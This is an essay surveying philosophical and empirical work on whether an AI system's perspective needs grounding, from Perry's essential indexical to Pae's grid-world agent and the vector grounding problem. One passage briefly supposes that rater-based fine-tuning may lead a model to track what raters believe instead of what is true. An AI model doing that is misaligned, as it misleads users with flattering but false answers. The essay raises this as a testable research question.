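*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 1,172 questions about agents in simulated homes. The questions cover what an agent can see, which way is left for it, what it knows and how to guide it. Accuracy rose from 61.1 to 87.1 percent when the models received accurate records of the physical scene, so many of the errors came from misreading the scene. Even with the records, the models had trouble with uncertain beliefs and with choosing actions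 that complemented another agent's.

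## Whether a perspective needs grounding

A program that can rotate a scene to any viewpoint could do well on a test like FlipSet even if none of those viewpoints were its own. People who doubt that a machine can have its own perspective may mean that it lacks a body, experience, thoughts about itself as itself, or a connection between its internal states and the world. A system can have some of these without the others. A thermostat's sensor connects it to the room, but the thermostat has no thoughts about itself. A chatbot can use the word "I" correctly without a body.

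### Thoughts about oneself as oneself

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that the sugar was coming from his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but it took a new belief, which he would express as "I am making a mess", to make him stop.

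Perry argues that no way of referring to him other than "I" explains why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings back the word "I". A long description has the same problem, and it may also be inaccurate. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in the store after forgetting that he had shaved. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. In another of Perry's examples, a professor knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises that it starts now.

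The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes a case from David Lewis in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. If that is possible, someone can know everything about what the world is like and still not know their own place in it.

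Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that action requires any special first-person thought. In one of their examples, François believes that François is about to be shot and that François will be safe if he ducks under the table. He wants François not to be shot, so he ducks. Neither belief contains "I". Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue that one successful explanation of this kind would show that action doesn't need indexical thoughts.

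Something still has to connect these beliefs to François's body and not to someone else's. Cappelen and Dever use an action inventory, which contains the actions an agent can perform. François may have intentions about what various people should do, but only those that match an action in his inventory lead to movement. A review of their book *The Inessential Indexical* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a similar example about a fax machine. To press its buttons, a person needs information about where the buttons are relative to their own body. But Cappelen and Dever say that the person's thoughts need to represent only the buttons and their positions in space.

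They also think Perry's story is an ordinary case of not realising that two names refer to the same person. Someone could search a supermarket for Clark Kent, to tell him he is making a mess, while repeatedly walking past Superman. Learning that they are the same person would change the searcher's behaviour too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may show we don't need a new theory of what people believe, but it doesn't show that beliefs about oneself are the same as other beliefs. Perry may still have a way of thinking of himself that differs from every name and description.

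The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* describes two objections to the action inventory. If the action is ducking, it is also available to Anais, who is in the same room, so the inventory doesn't explain why only François ducks. If the action is "François ducks", Stephan Torre offers a counterexample in which Anais has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know she has it. The action is in her inventory, but she presumably won't perform it. Torre concludes that an agent must also believe that the action is one of its own.

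Torre's objection is convincing when applied to people, who have to consider what they can do. A simple robot doesn't need a belief about which wheels it controls, because its commands can only reach the wheels it is wired to.

### Which robot is robot 7?

Suppose ten delivery robots share a map that shows each robot's number, position and battery charge. All ten receive the message "Robot 7 must recharge". Like Lewis's gods, they have the same complete information, but only one of them should drive to the charger.

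The usual solution is to store a number in each robot's memory, so that it acts only on messages addressed to that number. If a technician accidentally swaps the stored numbers of robots 3 and 7, robot 7 ignores a message telling it to recharge and runs out of power, while robot 3 drives to the charger with a full battery. Every entry on the shared map is still correct, but the stored numbers connect the two robots to each other's entries.

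A robot that has lost its number could identify itself by turning on the spot and seeing which robot on the map turns. It could also compare its battery gauge with the charges on the map, if no two are the same. Both methods work because the robot can turn only its own wheels and its gauge measures only its own battery. This physical connection gives the robot information that it couldn't get from the map alone.

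So the robot needs something that does the job of "I", but it doesn't have to be an indexical. Ruth Millikan imagined creatures that each have a private name for themselves, which they use only in thoughts about their own place in the world. The name always refers to the same creature, so it isn't an indexical, but it does what "I" does for us. The robot's stored number is similar if the robot uses it to decide which messages to obey. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Millikan also argues that the relations an agent must take into account when it acts are generally different from the relation between "I" and the person who uses it. To pick up a parcel, for example, a robot needs the parcel's distance and direction, but doesn't need a record that the robot planning the movement is also the one that will make it.

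Some actions don't even require a stored number. A robot with the rule "below 20 percent, go to the charger" will recharge in time because the rule uses the robot's own battery gauge. The robot needs to identify itself only when information about it arrives under a name or on a shared map. Similarly, a robot told to recharge at noon could drive to the charger at nine, so it can't work out when to leave from its inventory of actions alone. It also needs a clock that shows the current time.

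In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintained that there are, at least in his original sense. To test this in a robot, we could erase its stored number. If it still recharged when told that robot 7 must recharge, and no other component had replaced the number, this would support Cappelen and Dever. If the robots learned their behaviour, researchers could look for activity that encodes which robot each one is and then change it. If a robot then started obeying messages for robot 3, it would be relying on a self-locating state. That would not show that every possible agent needs one, and Cappelen and Dever could say that the activity was part of the robot's action inventory. The two sides would then agree about how the robot works and disagree mainly about whether to call part of it a thought about itself.

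### A body

*Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) draws two claims from phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience. The first is that experience always comes from a standpoint, and the second is that this standpoint is a living body. People encounter things as inviting, frightening or unimportant, rather than first forming a neutral picture of the world and then locating themselves in it. They are also aware of themselves through moving and feeling before they think about themselves, so someone who feels their own arm throw something knows that they are the one throwing it.

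Pae doesn't think the body has to be biological. It may be enough for information about the agent's own condition to affect how it perceives the world. To explore this, Pae simulated an agent on a 15-by-15 grid. Its observations are less noisy towards the right, and conditions are better for its body towards the top.

The condition of the body is a single number u, which changes at each step:

uₜ₊₁ = 0.995uₜ − 0.002 − 0.001m + 0.05A

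Here m is 1 if the agent moved and 0 if it stayed, and A runs from about 0.5 in the top row to −0.5 in the bottom row. If u is 0, resting for one step raises it by 0.023 in the top row and lowers it by 0.027 in the bottom row. The agent doesn't have a set point, since a higher u is always better.

The agent can't observe u directly. It receives a bodily signal, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which lies between 0 and 1 and changes little near either end. The signal rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as u goes from 0 to 1, but only from 0.98 to 0.99 as u goes from 4 to 5. The agent also receives a noisy reading of how good the four neighbouring squares are for its body.

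Pae uses "perspective" to mean a set of numbers in the agent that changes slowly. Errors in the agent's predictions about its body affect this perspective, and most of it carries over from one episode to the next. The perspective changes how the agent combines what it observes outside with what it senses inside, so the same input can have a different effect after a bad period than after a good one.

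Another part of the agent predicts how u would change if the agent repeated each action for several steps. A separate link, which Pae calls conation, uses these predictions to score each action and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. Training pushes the agent's policy towards these probabilities. Without the link, the agent still learns to predict what is good for its body, but nothing trains it to act on those predictions.

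Pae trained 30 agents of each of three types and measured where they spent their time in the last 50 of 180 episodes. The grid has nine equal zones, so an agent that spread its time evenly would spend 11.1 percent of it in the top-right zone. In a separate test, Pae lowered u by 0.08 at each of 20 successive steps and then measured how far the perspective variable differed from its course in an undisturbed run. The table gives the medians.

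| Version | Time in top-right zone | Time at the bottom | Change in perspective after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 69.0% | 2.2% | 0.25 |
| Without the link to action | 38.4% | 14.6% | 0.19 |
| Body cut off from the perspective variable | 70.1% | 2.2% | 0.04 |

All three versions learned to predict changes in u well, so poor prediction doesn't explain the lower figure of 38.4 percent. An agent with no preference between top and bottom would spend about 33 percent of its time in the top-right zone if it always kept to the right, where its observations are clearer. The link therefore seems to account for most of the agents' preference for the top.

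It would be surprising if the link had no effect, because it trains the policy to choose actions that should raise u, much as a reward does. Pae rejects this comparison because the prediction network learns about changes in the body, and an agent can make those predictions without acting on them. That describes the prediction network well, but once the link trains the policy on the network's output, the difference from ordinary reward learning seems small.

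The last column shows the results for the perspective variable itself. When the body was connected to it, the variable still showed a trace of the disturbance after the disturbance ended. Pae also gave the altered perspective to agents that received identical inputs and found that it changed how they combined those inputs. But disconnecting the body from the variable made almost no difference to where the agents went, so an observer who only watched them move could not tell which ones had the kind of perspective Pae is interested in.

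Pae takes this as evidence that how a situation affects an agent is separate from what the agent does about it. A sceptic could reply that many things retain traces of their past. A house with thick walls stays cool for hours after a cold night, which affects how it responds to the morning sun, but we don't think it has a point of view. Pae concludes that the design implements an aspect of subjective experience, without claiming that the agent is conscious. That conclusion depends on the phenomenologists being right about what experience is, which the experiment doesn't test.

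It is unclear whether the signal u has to come from a body. The equation for u would be the same if u were the temperature of a distant room that responded in the same way to the agent's position and movements. If an agent given that temperature developed the same kind of perspective variable, a signal with the right pattern would be enough, whether or not it came from a body. The case for a body would be stronger if agents with bodily signals could do something that agents with equally informative signals from elsewhere could not, such as work out which robot they are on a shared map.

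If a system without a body kept a stable viewpoint of its own across many situations, that could be evidence that a perspective doesn't require a body. A phenomenologist might object that such a system only describes a viewpoint without having one. For this objection to be more than a matter of definition, they would have to specify in advance what difference a real viewpoint would make.

### A connection between internal states and the world

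A cleaning robot can have a false belief about a charger only if something inside the robot is about that charger. In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, apart from the meaning people give them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each word leads only to more words and never to the things they stand for. This is the symbol grounding problem. STRIPS has it too, because if we replaced every name in a planning problem with a nonsense word, the program could still find the same plan.

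*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that the same question arises for language models, even though they process lists of numbers instead of symbols. It discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a very intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in their place. It has never encountered a coconut or a tree, so its messages about them seem to mean nothing to it.

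Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for at least five things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them as follows, with the word "charger" as an example:

| Type of grounding | What it connects the word "charger" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual chargers |
| Sensorimotor | Images of chargers and movements for plugging in |
| Relational | Other words, such as "battery" and "socket" |
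| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "charger" |
| Epistemic | Information about chargers in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because all the other kinds connect one representation to another, and these relations can fit the world in more than one way. Suppose a robot knows only that room 1 is next to room 2, room 2 next to room 3, and room 3 next to room 4. It could number the rooms from either end of the building. A single fixed point, such as a sign on the door of room 1, would determine which end is correct.

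Language models can learn much of this structure from text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of how direction words applied to a grid drawn in text. The model could then use other direction words correctly, even in rotated grids. It seems to have learned from text how directions relate to each other, then used the examples to work out which word matched which direction in the grid.

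Coelho Mollo and Millière follow mainstream theories of representation in setting two requirements for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and evolution or learning must have selected it because it carries that information. The second requirement makes mistakes possible. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong, whereas a brain cell that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake if it fires when there is no edge.

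They think that a language model trained only on text can meet both requirements without a body. That text comes from people who live in the world, so it carries indirect information about the world. Most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but they can still think about it. Developers then commonly fine-tune a model using people's ratings of its answers, which are based partly on truthfulness. This training favours internal states that help make the model's answers match the facts.

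A body isn't enough for grounding either. In the robot system SayCan, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software controls the robot's movements. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot succeeds, so attaching it to a body gives its internal states no new connection to apples. Images alone also don't help. The model CLIP learns to connect words with pictures by matching pictures with captions, but its training doesn't reward it for getting anything right about the world.

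To show how little sensory data may achieve by itself, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have very rich sensory associations but, like a language model, it would have access only to records of other people's contact with the world.

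A body does help when the agent learns from what the body does. Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a simulated room to learn the name of an unfamiliar object, such as a "dax", and then rewarded it for following instructions about that object. Its training depended on whether it picked up the right thing, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think its internal states refer to the simulated objects. In a later post about their paper, they discuss newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn perception and action together. Training can then select internal states because they help the robot succeed.

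Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument for text-only models depends on what fine-tuning selects for. If raters reward answers because they sound true, the model may have learned to track what raters believe rather than what is true. Researchers could test this on subjects where most raters are wrong. It would support the argument if the internal states that determine the model's answers follow the facts, and count against it if they follow the raters' mistakes.

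In a comment on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objects to the whole approach because a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature, yet the thermometer understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that language models' internal states can be about things, not that the models understand anything. The next comment raises the harder point that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple controller because they lead to successful behaviour, so the theory may have to count these states as meaningful too. One could accept this and say that a thermostat represents the temperature in a very limited way, but referential grounding would then be easy to achieve and much less than most people mean by having a perspective.

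Goldstein and Levinstein defend language models against the objection that the models lack sensory grounding. They point out that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model's internal activity, so there is a causal chain from cats to the model. The chain doesn't have to run directly from the thing to its representation. A barometer can represent an approaching storm without the storm causing the reading, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

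They also argue that a capable reader can form hypotheses about what produced a text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Adam Shai and colleagues found some support for this in small networks trained on sequences from a hidden process. The networks developed internal states arranged as theory predicts for the best possible beliefs about the process. Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided about the octopus. It has information about a catapult that the islanders describe, but it may not have internal states that match the catapult's structure and affect its answers.

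Finally, they note that the objection doesn't apply to models that also take image input, such as GPT-4o. Coelho Mollo and Millière would not accept this reply as it stands, because they think a model can learn patterns in images without representing the things in them. Adding image input addresses the concern that models lack sensory input, but not the question of what their training selected for.

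The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces disputes over these models to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Stegemann's objection is an example. He holds that no description of causes can fully capture understanding, so experiments on a model's training or internal activity would not change his mind.

### Experience

"Experience" can mean taking part in something or having feelings about it. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) is mainly about taking part. It distinguishes third-person social reasoning, which a system can learn from descriptions of other people's lives, from first-person social reasoning, which comes from being involved. Most theory of mind tests require reasoning about a situation from the outside, and language models may have an advantage on them because they were trained on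 so many novels and online discussions.

The draft cites two tests in support. In FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, models performed much worse when they had to track individual viewpoints in a conversation. They often reasoned as if characters knew things they had not been told, and they had trouble separating relevant from irrelevant information. In 2024, Guiyang Hou and colleagues found that models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 did much worse when reasoning from a first-person perspective than when the same situations were rewritten as third-person stories. Van der Meulen and colleagues don't give scores for either test, so their account doesn't show how large these effects were.

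One interpretation of the results is that real social experience matters. Research on people gives this some support. People are faster and more accurate on false-belief stories when the characters and objects are familiar from their own culture. Autistic people may understand each other better than they understand non-autistic people, and the reverse also seems to hold. An AI system has different senses from ours and no need for food or water, so it shares less with us than any two people do with each other. But familiarity could also come from reading.

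The rewritten stories are a problem for the idea that the models failed because they lacked experience. Changing "you" to "Sam" doesn't give a model any social experience. If the change improves its answers, the model already had most of the knowledge it needed but failed to use it from the first-person viewpoint, possibly because models have read many more third-person stories. Van der Meulen and colleagues could reply that people learn to use such knowledge from the first-person viewpoint by taking part in social life.

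The FANToM result is harder to interpret because following a conversation is demanding from any viewpoint. A model has to track who heard what and exclude people irrelevant to the question. These demands could lower its score even if experience made no difference.

The persuasion game by Moore and colleagues provides some evidence against this explanation. Hiding the target program's beliefs and values made o3 much less successful but had no such effect on people, so the hidden version wasn't harder for everyone. People may have done better because they have practiced asking questions all their lives. But o3 may also have had trouble planning a series of questions, which more training could fix without anything like a human social life.

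GPT-5 succeeded in Slater and colleagues' belief-producing task, but this doesn't settle whether a perspective needs grounding, because the model controlled the characters from outside the story and none of them interacted with it.

A better test would use two versions of each situation that differ only in whether the model is one of the characters. Both would have the same facts, length and amount of irrelevant conversation, and people would answer the questions too. If the first-person version was still harder for the models but not for people, the models would have a problem with the viewpoint itself. If the difference disappeared, the earlier drops probably came from the extra demands of the task.

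Researchers could test whether experience is the remedy by training two copies of a model. One would take part in conversations and learn from how they turned out. The other would learn from transcripts of the same conversations, with the same information about the results. If only the first copy improved at first-person reasoning, taking part would provide something that reading can't. If both improved equally, reading the transcripts would be enough. Neither result would show whether the model had felt anything during the conversations.
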